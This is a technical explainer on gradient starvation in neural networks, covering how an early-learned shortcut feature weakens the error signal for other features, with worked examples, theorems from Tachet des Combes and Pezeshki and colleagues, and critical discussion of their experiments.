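# Gradient starvation: how features learned early suppress the learning of others

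## What is gradient starvation?

Gradient starvation occurs when a feature that a neural network learns early suppresses the learning of others. Once a classifier has learned one predictive feature, its errors on the training examples shrink. The gradient, the signal the network learns from, shrinks too, leaving little for learning other features that predict the label just as well. The network can reach near-perfect training accuracy while barely using those features.

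The term dates from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018), which proved under strong assumptions that a common feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020; published at NeurIPS in 2021) developed a fuller theory. It proved that in very wide networks, strengthening one feature can weaken the network's response to another, and it proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs. It also claimed, rather boldly, that starvation is a leading cause of networks' tendency to learn some features and neglect others.

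### Classifiers, features and shortcuts

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes. For example, a network might sort photographs of faces by hair colour, where the label y is +1 for blond and −1 for not blond. The network turns each photograph into a single number, the logit f. A positive logit means "blond", a negative one means "not blond", and a logit far from zero means high confidence. The sigmoid function, σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^−f), converts the logit into a probability that the person is blond.

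The margin m is the logit multiplied by the true label, m = y·f. It measures how right the network is, whichever class the example belongs to. A margin of 5 means the network is confidently right, −5 means it is confidently wrong, and 0 means it gives both classes equal probability.

A feature is any property of the input that helps predict the label. Only some features remain predictive outside the training data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) illustrates the difference with this same hair-colour task, which comes from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The hair itself is the core feature. Gender is a shortcut, because only 1,387 of the roughly 162,000 training photographs show blond men, by Pezeshki and colleagues' count. A network that labels every man "not blond" will seldom be wrong in training, but it will misclassify every blond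 man.

The boundary between the two kinds of feature is less settled than this suggests. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut. Existing definitions disagree about a case that matters here, in which the spurious feature adds no information about the label beyond what the core feature provides during training. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls a feature spurious if its relation to the label changes between training and test. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) also requires the spurious feature to carry information about the label during training that the core feature lacks.

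If the core feature determines the label in every training example, no other feature can add information about the label. The stricter definition therefore counts no other feature as a shortcut, even one the network relies on heavily. Yet starvation is most puzzling in this case, because a perfect feature was available and the network did not use it. The looser definition is therefore the useful one. Under it, a shortcut predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, and a core feature remains predictive in all the settings of interest.

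### How the error signal fades

Classifiers are usually trained to minimize a measure of error called cross-entropy. For one example with margin m, it equals log(1 + e^−m), which is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. It keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Gradient descent computes how the average loss would change with each of the network's weights, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

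For a single example the chain rule splits the gradient into parts:

gradient of the loss = −σ(−m) · y · (gradient of the logit)

The gradient of the logit describes how the output would change if the weights changed, and it depends on the features in the input. The label y only sets the direction. The remaining factor, σ(−m), is the error signal, and it equals the probability that the network currently gives to the wrong class. It falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so an example classified this confidently has about one seventy-fifth of its original effect on the weights.

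All the features in an example share one error signal. If the network reaches a margin of 5 using gender alone, the error signal for hair colour is still only 0.007.

The numbers in this example are invented to give a sense of scale. Let the logit be f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero, and let every training example have both features, x₁ = 4y and x₂ = y. Either feature alone is enough to classify every example correctly, but the first is four times as large. The margin is 4w₁ + w₂. The same error signal scales both weight updates, so each step of gradient descent raises w₁ four times as much as w₂.

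At the first step, w₂ grows as fast as it would if the first feature did not exist. After that, the first feature raises the margin, which shrinks the error signal. With a learning rate of 0.01, the margin reaches 5 after about 900 steps, with 4.7 coming from the first feature and 0.3 from the second. On a new input that contains only the second feature, this classifier assigns the right class a probability of 57%. If the second feature had been alone in training, the margin would have taken about 15,000 steps to reach 5, but the classifier would then assign the right class a probability of over 99% on the same input.

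Training for longer works in principle, because the error signal never reaches zero. But the second feature's own contribution reaches 5 only when the total margin reaches 85, and the error signal becomes so small along the way that this takes about 5 × 10^37 steps. Starvation in this example is therefore a slowdown, but one that is endless for practical purposes. The second feature also contributes less than it would have by itself. The ratio of the two weights stays constant throughout training, so tracking only that ratio would not reveal the starvation.

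This depends on the two features occurring in the same examples. The gender shortcut misclassifies a blond man, so his example has a negative margin and an error signal above one half, and it continues to change the weights. Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a classifier must sort into toxic and harmless. They tracked the size of each example's gradient during training, separately for the majority of comments, which the shortcut fits, and a minority, which it does not. In an ordinary classifier, the majority's gradient quickly vanished, while the minority's started high and decayed later.

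That fits the first half of the explanation. It is weaker evidence for the second half, because gradients shrink in any classifier that fits its training data, and the measurement cannot show that the network would have learned the core feature if the signal had lasted.

A comparison in the same paper comes somewhat closer. A generative classifier learns to model the whole text given its label, so its gradient should not fade, and it did not. With the same architecture and number of parameters, it scored 61.4% on its worst group of comments, against 35.7% for the ordinary classifier, though its overall accuracy was lower (79.8% against 91.4%). This is suggestive, but modelling the whole text also forces a network to learn features it could otherwise skip, regardless of the gradient's size.

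### The two-moon demonstration

Pezeshki and colleagues introduce gradient starvation with the "two moons" example, in which two classes of points form facing crescents in the plane. They train a small network to tell the classes apart, using 500 hidden ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. When no straight line can separate the crescents, the network learns a curved boundary that winds between them.

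Then they open a gap of 0.1 between the classes along the horizontal axis and leave the data otherwise unchanged. The learned boundary is now almost a straight line that lies close to the points and separates the classes using only the horizontal axis.

The horizontal coordinate is now enough to get every example right. To explain the picture, they hypothesise that the network can push its loss close to zero with that coordinate alone, which leaves too little gradient for it to learn to use the other one. Their proof comes later and concerns a more idealised network.

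Pezeshki and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on the full dataset and averaged the boundary over ten runs, each with new points and new starting weights. The boundary stayed straight when they added weight decay, which penalises large weights, dropout, which switches off random units during training, or batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, did not curve it either, nor did longer training, a different architecture or a different coordinate system.

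A boundary like this causes problems even when the training loss is nearly zero. It runs so close to the data that a small change to an input can move that input into the wrong class. And because the network doesn't use the vertical axis, it will classify a point far above or below both crescents with high confidence, even though it had no training data there.

The straight line may partly reflect the size of the starting weights, however. In *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*, Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021) trained a similar network, with 100 hidden units, on two-dimensional data that a line can separate, also using cross-entropy. The boundary came out nearly straight when the starting weights were tiny (a standard deviation of 0.001) but curved when they were huge (a standard deviation of 30).

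Sarussi and colleagues prove that the boundary becomes approximately linear when the hidden units gather into two tight clusters, as they do when the starting weights are small. The proof relies on a variant of ReLU that passes on a fraction of each negative input, and it fails for the plain ReLU used in the two-moon network. But Pezeshki and colleagues do not report varying the scale of the starting weights, and a straight boundary on separable data is not enough to show starvation, though both explanations could be true.

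### When starvation helps

A straight line also solves the separated two-moon problem. If new points come from the same two crescents, the horizontal coordinate will still separate the classes, and a simpler boundary may even be the better choice.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues, who named the effect, suggested from the start that it might partly explain why networks large enough to memorise a training set with random labels still do well on new data. This was a puzzle then and to a degree still is. For example, a large network could memorise the label of one dog photograph from a scratch in its corner. But if the network already recognises the dog from features the dog shares with thousands of others, the photograph's error signal is close to zero and the network doesn't learn the scratch. On this view, gradient descent applies a kind of Occam's razor, because the network learns the simplest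 explanation first.

Pezeshki and colleagues make the same conjecture and call the effect implicit regularisation, the usual term for protection against overfitting that nobody deliberately built in. It remains a conjecture in both papers, and it covers only the examples that the network gets right using the dominant feature. The exceptions keep a strong error signal, and Li and colleagues describe how the network tends to overfit to this minority once it has used the shortcut to fit the majority. The network may therefore learn the scratch on a blond man's photograph even though it doesn't learn the scratch on the dog.

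Gradient starvation does harm when the dominant feature no longer predicts the label. The network never learned the rare but informative features, so it cannot use them when they appear alone. Whether starvation helps or hurts therefore depends on the data the network is later used on, which cannot be determined from the training set.

Pezeshki and colleagues explain the harmful case with a chess book, an example they borrow from *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020). The original example uses two second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner marked the best moves in the first book with red arrows, and somebody wrote out the solutions by hand in the second. A learner can score perfectly on both by reading the arrows and the handwriting, or by learning chess, but only learning chess will help with a third book.

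Parascandolo and colleagues observe that training stops once the loss is low enough, which is close to the idea of starvation. But they attribute much of the problem to gradient descent averaging over examples, which keeps any pattern that helps on some of them. Their remedy is to compare the books and keep only the patterns that work in both. This should discard the arrows, which are useless in the second book, and the handwriting, which is useless in the first.

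Pezeshki and colleagues remove the second book and argue that the puzzles in the first already contain everything needed to learn chess. The network leaves this information unused because learning the arrows has brought the loss close to zero. They do not object to the network learning the arrows, only to its failure to learn chess as well.

The argument assumes that the network would have learned chess without the arrows. A single book of puzzles may well be too small for that, in which case the arrows did not prevent the network from learning chess.

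## How does a common feature slow the learning of a rarer one?

In the worked example above, both features appeared in every training example and one was larger. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved the first theorem about gradient starvation for a different case, in which two features are equally informative but one is more common. They showed that a network can be almost certain about every training example and still be unsure about an input that has only the rarer feature. Their model is very simple, and the paper appeared at a workshop at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. Pezeshki and colleagues later replaced frequency with strength.

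### The two-feature model

Suppose every example of one class has feature 1, a fraction p of them also has feature 2, and no example of the other class has either. For instance, every spam message might contain a link and one in ten might also contain the word "lottery", while legitimate messages contain neither. Either feature is then enough to identify a message as spam, but "lottery" never appears without a link during training. Will a spam filter trained on these messages catch a message that contains "lottery" but no link?

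The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains on cross-entropy. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Two inputs from the same class always have a positive dot product, and two inputs from different classes never do. A flat boundary through the origin therefore separates the classes.
- At the start of training, each hidden unit responds to only one of the classes and outputs zero for the other.
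- Each unit's output weight starts with the correct sign for its class.

Under these assumptions, a unit that starts out responding to spam responds only to spam throughout training, and legitimate messages never change its weights. This makes it possible to study one class by itself.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues admit that the first assumption is very strong. The second is also demanding, because it requires the first layer to separate the classes before training, which random starting weights would not normally do. When they relax this second assumption for a single unit and one example from each class, the two examples compete for the unit. Except for a few finely balanced starting points, one example wins, and the original equations apply from then on.

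Now take one hidden unit for the spam class, and let the learning rate be infinitesimally small. Let z be the unit's output weight, and let α and β measure how strongly the unit responds to features 1 and 2. If both features have length one, an example with only feature 1 has a margin of zα, and an example with both has a margin of z(α + β). The two weights then grow at these rates:

α′ = p · z · σ(−z(α + β)) + (1 − p) · z · σ(−zα)

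β′ = p · z · σ(−z(α + β))

Each σ term is the error signal from the previous section. The model learns feature 1 from all the examples, but it learns feature 2 only from the fraction p that contain it, and α has already reduced the error signal in all of those.

### Why the rarer feature falls behind

The proof shows that if both weights start out positive and α starts at least 1/p times as large as β, then α stays at least 1/p times as large as β.

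Nothing in the second equation is negative, so β never shrinks and stays positive. An example with both features therefore always has a larger margin than an example with feature 1 alone, and so a smaller error signal. Replacing the larger signal, σ(−zα), with the smaller one can only lower the first equation:

α′ ≥ p · z · σ(−z(α + β)) + (1 − p) · z · σ(−z(α + β)) = z · σ(−z(α + β)) = β′/p

α starts at least 1/p times as large as β and always grows at least 1/p times as fast, so it remains at least 1/p times as large.

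Next, suppose that training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. The examples with only feature 1 get there last, when zα = log((1 − δ)/δ). An input with only feature 2 has a logit of zβ, which is at most p times zα. Putting this through the sigmoid gives the theorem:

probability of the right class, given feature 2 alone ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−p · log((1 − δ)/δ)))

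With p = 0.1 and a training confidence of 99.99%, the logarithm is 9.21, a tenth of that is 0.92, and the sigmoid of 0.92 is about 72%. So the filter assigns a spam probability of at least 99.99% to every spam message it trained on, but at most 72% to a message that contains "lottery" and no link.

The theorem gives these upper limits on the network's confidence when it sees feature 2 alone:

| Training confidence | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
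|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 71% | 61% | 51% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 86% | 72% | 52% |

The higher training confidence barely affects how well the network learns a feature that half the examples share, but when only one example in a hundred has the feature, the network does hardly better than chance.

These figures slightly overstate the effect, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues point out in an appendix, because with p = 0.1 feature 1 must start with at least ten times the weight of feature 2. They also prove a version of the result without this head start, which adds z(β₀ − pα₀) to the limit on the logit, where α₀ and β₀ are the starting weights. If both weights start at 0.1, and z equals α when training stops, the 72% becomes about 77% and the 52% about 60%. The head start therefore matters most for the rarest features, but it accounts for only part of the effect.

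The factor p reflects more than frequency. Feature 2 takes part in a tenth of the updates and ends up with at most a tenth of the weight, but rarity alone would hold it back far less. In the same paper, Tachet des Combes and colleagues derive a formula for how a network learns a class that has a single feature. In that case, cutting the share of updates to a tenth only makes learning take ten times as long.

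The baseline is the same data without feature 1, where feature 2 still gets only a tenth of the updates but has no competitor. By the time the network would have reached 99.99% confidence on a feature that is always present, the paper's formula gives it about 99.8% confidence in feature 2. Logits grow roughly with the logarithm of training time, so losing nine tenths of that time lowers confidence only slightly. With feature 1 back in the data, the limit is 72%, and starvation accounts for nearly all of the shortfall from 99.99%.

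### Delay or permanent loss?

The theorem's limit depends on when training stops. For any p above zero, the limit approaches 100% as training confidence does. So the theorem shows that the network learns the rarer feature late, not that it never learns it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues summarize their result by saying that the network will not classify an input containing only feature 2 with high confidence, but this holds only if training stops at a given point rather than continuing forever.

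The growth equations show that confidence in this model rises along with its upper bound, which the rising bound alone does not prove. The weight β never shrinks. The output weight z grows without limit, because z² − α² − β² stays constant during training while α keeps growing. The product zβ, which is the logit for feature 2 alone, therefore grows without limit too, so the common feature only delays the learning of feature 2.

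It is a very long delay, though. For the limit to reach 99% with p = 0.1, the network's error on the training examples would have to fall to about 10^−20. By the paper's formula, this takes at least 10^15 times as long as reaching 99.99%. With plain gradient descent in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the updates would become too small to change the weights at all long before then. (The hinge loss, which the same paper also analyses, does not even allow this in theory, because learning ends once the margin reaches 1.)

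Linear classifiers behave similarly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy raises every training margin without limit. This doesn't show that the rare feature's weight keeps growing, since every training example of the class has the common feature and the margins could grow through that feature alone. But they also worked out how fast each part of the weights grows in unusual datasets, which include the two-feature data. For these data, their result implies that after t steps the common feature's weight has grown like log t and the rare feature's weight like log log t.

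Both weights go to infinity, so the classifier's confidence on an input with the rare feature alone approaches 100%. For p = 0.1, solving the linear equations shows that reaching 99% takes more than 10^380 steps. But the ratio of the rare feature's weight to the common one's goes to zero. When the two features point to different classes, the classifier follows the common one, by a margin that keeps growing as training continues.

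In the 2018 model, the common feature predicts the label correctly in every training example, so there are no exceptions to discourage relying on it. Shortcuts in real data usually have exceptions, like the blond men in CelebA, and these can greatly shorten the delay. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained two-layer networks on strings of +1s and −1s. The label was the product of certain entries, the core feature, and the shortcut was a simpler product of other entries that usually matched the label. The network learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable. Yet even when the shortcut matched the label 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

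Qiu and colleagues trained their networks on fresh examples throughout. With a limited dataset, slower learning of the core feature went along with worse final performance, so a delay can do lasting harm if the data run out first. Learning time barely changed as the shortcut became more reliable, until reliability passed a threshold and learning time rose sharply. They suggest that this happens because, beyond the threshold, the shortcut has the larger gradient from the start, and because a very reliable shortcut is hard to unlearn. Neither effect is quite starvation, so not all of the delay is evidence for it.

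A delay also occurs in Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a shortcut. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, the network learns the colour quickly, and the digit becomes dominant only later in training.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a less artificial network by dropping the assumption that the first layer separates the classes from the start. They train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network from random weights, using cross-entropy loss and random batches of fresh data. The inputs are again strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature is whether the first two entries differ, and the shortcut is the third entry, which usually matches the label.

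The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, the shortcut leads only because it had a better start. Both features grow by a similar percentage at each step, and neither slows the other. The second phase, which takes up most of training, begins once the shortcut has given most examples a large margin. The shortcut then suppresses the core feature by weakening the error signal. The main term in the core feature's growth is multiplied by this fading signal, e^−γ, where γ is the average margin the shortcut produces.

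The theorem requires exceptions to become rarer as the strings get longer, at a rate faster than one over the logarithm of the length. Accuracy then approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions, even after as many steps as the network would need to learn the core feature without the shortcut. This result is stronger than the 2018 one in almost every respect, but it also covers only a limited period of training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that very wide networks learn the shortcut faster than the core feature, but its theorem likewise covers only the early stages of training.

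LaBonte and Muthukumar also ran simulations with a larger, fixed share of exceptions. The shortcut's weights first grew and then shrank, because the misclassified exceptions reduced them. This weakened the suppression and ended the delay in learning the core feature, which several units began to learn around step 500. The network retained the shortcut, but at the larger shares it eventually classified both the ordinary examples and the exceptions correctly.

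### The brightness test

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tested their idea on a dataset of 12,500 cat photographs and 12,500 dog photographs. They made every dog picture brighter than every cat picture by rescaling the pixel values, which normally run from 0 to 255, to between 0 and 127 for cats and between 128 and 255 for dogs. They trained a network similar to VGG16, a standard image classifier, with the Adam optimiser and no regularisation.

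The network correctly classified every training picture and every test picture altered in the same way. On unaltered test pictures, its accuracy was 43.2%, which is worse than guessing. The altered pictures still showed the animals' shapes, but the network could make little use of them without the brightness cue. The paper concludes that brightness, as the most frequent feature, starved all the others.

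This goes beyond what the experiment shows. The test measures how much the network relies on brightness, not the gradient available for learning shape, which is what the theory is about. Perhaps the network began to learn shape and the error signal faded before it got far. But it might also have learned a fair amount about shape while brightness had more influence on its output, or learned shape so slowly that it would have made little progress in that time anyway. Any of these could lead to poor results on the untouched pictures. A figure for the same network trained on unaltered photographs would at least help with the last possibility, but there is none.

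The rescaling halves the contrast of every training picture, so the untouched test pictures differ from the training pictures in contrast as well as brightness. Some of the errors may come from the difference in contrast.

It is also unclear whether frequency was responsible. Tachet des Combes and colleagues argue that whiskers and the arrangement of edges are much less frequent than the brightness cue. This is plausible for whiskers, but nearly every picture of a cat shows the cat's shape. Brightness is also far simpler than shape, and it is a very strong feature because it affects every pixel. The experiment changes frequency, simplicity and strength at once, and nothing in it corresponds to p.

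A closer test of the theorem would hold the brightness cue fixed, vary the share of pictures that contain a second cue, and track the gradient for the second cue during training. To check whether the network had learned about shape without using it, one could refit its last layer on pictures in which brightness no longer predicts the animal. Qiu and colleagues did the equivalent with their strings.

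## What does the neural tangent kernel derivation prove?

The 2018 theorem assumes that the network's first layer already separates the classes. Pezeshki and colleagues drop that assumption and allow any number of layers, but they assume the network is extremely wide. Their main theorem shows that when two features affect the same examples, strengthening the stronger one lowers the fully trained network's response to the weaker one. A "feature" here is a direction computed from the network's gradients, and it need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as hair or gender.

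### The neural tangent kernel regime

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. It is the dot product of the two inputs' logit gradients. In a network of ordinary size, each training step changes the weights, which also changes the kernel.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that this kernel stays constant during training when the hidden layers are infinitely wide. Their proof adds one layer at a time. With a single layer, the output is linear in the weights, so its gradient can't change, and this still holds in the infinite-width limit as each layer is added. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) gives the intuition. The random starting weights average out by the law of large numbers, so the kernel starts at a predictable value. As the width grows,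 the kernel stays roughly the same size, but its rate of change goes to zero.

In this NTK regime, the gradients from before training remain valid throughout, and the logit becomes

f(x) = g(x) · θ

Here g(x) is the gradient of the logit at the starting weights, and θ is the vector of each weight's change from its starting value. Pezeshki and colleagues also measure outputs relative to their starting values, which is equivalent to assuming that the untrained network outputs zero.

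The logit is a linear function of θ, although it is still a complicated function of the photograph because g(x) is. Training the network is therefore the same as fitting a linear classifier to a fixed, very long list of inputs, one for each weight. In this regime, the network only learns how much to use the features that its random starting weights provide, and learns no new ones.

### Directions, strengths and responses

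Take the gradient g(x) of every training example, multiply it by the example's label, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix G. The training margins are then m = Gθ. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into three parts:

G = U S Vᵀ

- Each column of V is a direction in which the weights can move. The directions are at right angles to each other.
- S is a diagonal matrix, and its entry s_j is the strength of direction j.
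- Column j of U lists how direction j affects each training example. These columns have length one and are also at right angles to each other.

Moving the weights one unit along direction j changes the margins by s_j times column j of U. An example's margin rises if its entry in that column is positive and falls if it is negative. If every entry is positive, the direction agrees with the label in every training example.

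Pezeshki and colleagues call these directions features and define the network's response to them as z = Uᵀm = S Vᵀθ. The response z_j is large when the margins closely follow the pattern in column j of U. To produce it, the weights must move a distance of z_j/s_j along direction j. A strong direction therefore needs less movement to give the same response, which matters once training penalises movement.

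Starvation now has a precise definition. Let z_j* be the response to direction j at the end of training. Direction i starves direction j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

In words, the network ends up responding less to direction j when direction i becomes stronger and nothing else changes. The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, so the definition makes sense only if we choose the sign that gives a positive response. The definition doesn't involve gradients or which direction the network learns first.

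### From weights to error signals

The loss is cross-entropy with weight decay, summed over the training examples:

L(θ) = Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The number λ sets how strongly training penalises movement of the weights. The logarithm makes this hard to minimise directly, so Pezeshki and colleagues rewrite it using the Legendre transform. The curve log(1 + e^(−m)) bends upwards everywhere, so it lies above its tangent lines, and its height at any margin is the height of the highest tangent there. Labelling each tangent by its downward slope α gives

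log(1 + e^(−m)) = max over α between 0 and 1 of [H(α) − αm]

where H(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α) is the binary entropy. The maximum is at α = σ(−m), which is exactly the error signal. At a margin of 2, for example, α is 0.119 and H(α) is 0.365. Subtracting 0.119 × 2 leaves 0.127, which is the cross-entropy at that margin.

Every training example now has its own variable αᵢ, and at the optimum αᵢ is that example's error signal. The margins appear only linearly, so for any given α the best θ is easy to find:

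θ = (1/λ) Gᵀα

The weights have moved along a sum of the examples' gradients, each weighted by its error signal. Substituting this back into the loss leaves a problem in α alone, known as the dual problem, which is to maximise

Σᵢ H(αᵢ) − (1/2λ) αᵀ U S² Uᵀ α

Pezeshki and colleagues solve it by continuous gradient ascent, with a learning rate η:

dα/dt = η [ log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ) U S² Uᵀ α ]

The first term in the brackets is the margin that would give an example the error signal α. The second is the margin that the weights produce. Ascent stops when the two are equal for every example.

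Theorem 1 shows that any such stopping point is attractive, meaning that the system returns to it after a small disturbance. The proof computes the matrix of derivatives at that point. The entropy contributes −1/(αᵢ(1 − αᵢ)) for each example, which is negative, and the remaining part can only make the matrix more negative. The same calculation shows that the objective is strictly concave, so it has only one stopping point.

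The responses at that point are

z* = (1/λ) S² Uᵀ α

The response to a direction is therefore its squared strength, divided by λ, times a weighted sum of the error signals. The strength of direction 1 enters the formula for z₂* only through the error signals α, so direction 1 can starve direction 2 only by changing them, as the informal account describes.

### When directions do not interact

The stopping condition has no general solution, so Pezeshki and colleagues approximate log(1 − α) by −α. This is accurate when the error signals are small, as they are when the weight decay is weak compared with the squared strengths. The condition becomes

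−log α = (1/λ) U (S² + λI) Uᵀ α

They can solve this exactly in two cases. In the first, all directions have the same strength s, so the matrix U cancels out and each example has its own equation, −log α = aα, with a = s²/λ + 1. The solution is α = W(a)/a, where the Lambert function W(a) is the number w for which w·e^w = a. With s = 2 and λ = 1, a is 5 and W(5) is about 1.327, so α is 0.265. Without the approximation it would be 0.261.

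In the second case, each direction affects only one example. The same formula applies, with each example using the strength of its own direction.

No direction starves another in either case. Directions with no example in common cannot compete for an error signal. Those of equal strength can share examples, but their effects on each other cancel until one becomes stronger.

### Why a stronger direction starves a weaker one

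To produce starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues start with two directions that affect one example each, and let them overlap slightly. With rows separated by a semicolon, the matrix is

U = ( √(1 − δ²), −δ ; δ, √(1 − δ²) )

Direction 1 mainly raises the margin of example 1, but also slightly raises that of example 2. Direction 2 mainly raises the margin of example 2, but slightly lowers that of example 1. They assume that the size of this overlap, δ, is small. In Lemma 1, they take the solution without overlap, replace the logarithm with its tangent at that solution, and solve the resulting linear equations for the corrected error signals.

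Theorem 2 then states that if s₁ is greater than s₂,

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

so direction 1 starves direction 2. Their expression for this derivative is long and full of Lambert functions, but it simplifies to

dz₂*/d(s₁²) ≈ −δ · (s₂²/λ²) · α₁(α₂ − α₁) / [(1 − log α₁)(1 − log α₂)]

where α₁ and α₂ are the error signals without overlap. Both logarithms are negative, so the denominator is positive. The whole expression is negative because α₁ is smaller than α₂: example 1 relies on the stronger direction, so the network fits it more confidently.

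The reason is easier to see by following a small increase ε in the response to direction 1. It raises the margin of example 1 by √(1 − δ²)·ε and the margin of example 2 by δ·ε. An error signal falls at the rate α(1 − α) as its margin rises, so both fall. The combined push on direction 2 is √(1 − δ²)·α₂ − δ·α₁, and it changes by

δ√(1 − δ²) · [α₁(1 − α₁) − α₂(1 − α₂)] · ε

Example 2 supports direction 2, and example 1 opposes it. Both lose some of their error signal, but the signal of example 1 is already small and has less to lose. Direction 2 therefore loses more support than opposition, and its response falls. (Under squared error, every example's signal falls at the same rate, so the two effects cancel.)

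This argument does not rely on approximating the logarithm or on δ being small. The response to direction 2 also adjusts, which dampens the change but cannot reverse its sign. For two examples, the result therefore holds exactly, even without weak overlap, whenever s₁ is greater than s₂ and δ is between 0 and 1/√2 (about 0.71). In that range, both error signals are below one half and α₁ is the smaller of the two, which makes the bracket negative.

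The restriction to two directions is more serious. Pezeshki and colleagues write that the same reasoning extends naturally to more directions, taken in pairs, but they don't prove it. With many directions, a change in one response alters all the others, and these indirect effects could in principle outweigh the direct one. Even simple data can violate the theorem's set-up, as *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows with a linear task.

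### The two-example calculation

In an appendix, Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two training examples and

U = ( 0.8, −0.6 ; 0.6, 0.8 )

They fix the second strength at 2 and raise the first from 2 to 6. Their plot shows z₁ rising and z₂ falling. Solving the exact equations with λ = 1 gives the values below. The rows for strengths of 0 and 20 are not in their plot and are included for comparison.

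| s₁ | Response z₁ | Response z₂ | Error signal, example 1 | Error signal, example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.530 | 0.460 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.209 | 0.261 | 0.261 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 0.202 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| 4 | 2.76 | 0.188 | 0.110 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 3.23 | 0.172 | 0.077 | 0.112 |
| 6 | 3.62 | 0.155 | 0.057 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 6.48 | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.019 |

As s₁ goes from 2 to 6, the response to direction 1 more than doubles, and the response to direction 2 falls by about a quarter. This is starvation, but it is fairly mild. It becomes severe only when direction 1 is far stronger than direction 2, as in the last row. (A penalty on the logits in place of weight decay would keep both responses constant in this example.)

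The overlap here is 0.6, which is too large for the approximation that the theorem relies on but within the range where the exact result holds. With an overlap of δ = 0.1, the same increase in s₁ lowers z₂ by only 3%, from 0.933 to 0.905. The proof therefore establishes the direction of the effect in a setting where the effect is small.

The response to direction 2 also rises a little at first, from 0.200 when direction 1 is absent to 0.209 when the two are equally strong. While direction 1 is the weaker of the two, strengthening it raises the response to direction 2, because the network then fits example 2 more confidently than example 1 and the bracket in the formula above is positive. At s₁ = 6, the response to direction 2 is 22% lower than when direction 1 is absent.

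By the definition, the weaker direction also starves the stronger one. With s₁ at 6, raising s₂ from 2 to 3 slightly lowers the response to direction 1, from 3.62 to 3.61. The definition describes competition for shared error signals, in which the weaker direction loses a much larger share of its response.

### The end of training and the order of learning

Theorem 2 doesn't involve the order in which the network learns features, whereas the usual account of gradient starvation depends on the network learning one before the other. With λ above zero, the loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent with a small enough learning rate reaches it from any starting point. In the last example with s₁ = 6, the response to direction 2 would still end up at 0.155 even if one first trained the network on direction 2 alone and let it use direction 1 only afterwards.

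Weight decay and shared error signals together limit learning along direction 2. Small weight changes along direction 1 can produce large margins. Once they have, the remaining errors are too small to offset the penalty for moving the weights far along direction 2.

The equation for α doesn't prove the order in which a network learns features either, because it describes gradient ascent on the dual problem, whereas training uses gradient descent on the network's weights. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that the two can follow different paths, and their plot for the two-example case shows them taking different paths to the same point.

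The ordinary training equation for the same model is not hard to write down. With a suitable unit of time, gradient descent on θ gives

dz_j/dt = s_j² (Uᵀα)_j − λz_j

In the two-example case with s₁ = 6, both error signals start at one half, and the response to direction 1 initially grows 63 times as fast as the response to direction 2. A factor of nine comes from the squared strengths. The other factor of seven arises because the two examples both support direction 1 but have opposing effects on direction 2. So the network learns the stronger direction first here, and the error signals fade as it does so, but the theorem doesn't depend on this.

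The theorem applies only with weight decay. Pezeshki and colleagues allow λ = 0 in their loss, but the dual problem divides by λ. If the classes are separable, cross-entropy without weight decay has no minimum at which to compare responses, and the common feature in the 2018 model only delays the learning of the rarer one. With weight decay, the reduced response is permanent, because longer training only brings the network closer to the same minimum.

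### Are singular directions features?

For the CelebA hair-colour task, the matrix G would have one row per training photograph and one column per network weight. Its singular directions depend on the photographs and the random starting weights. A singular direction need not correspond to gender or hair colour, and may well mix the two.

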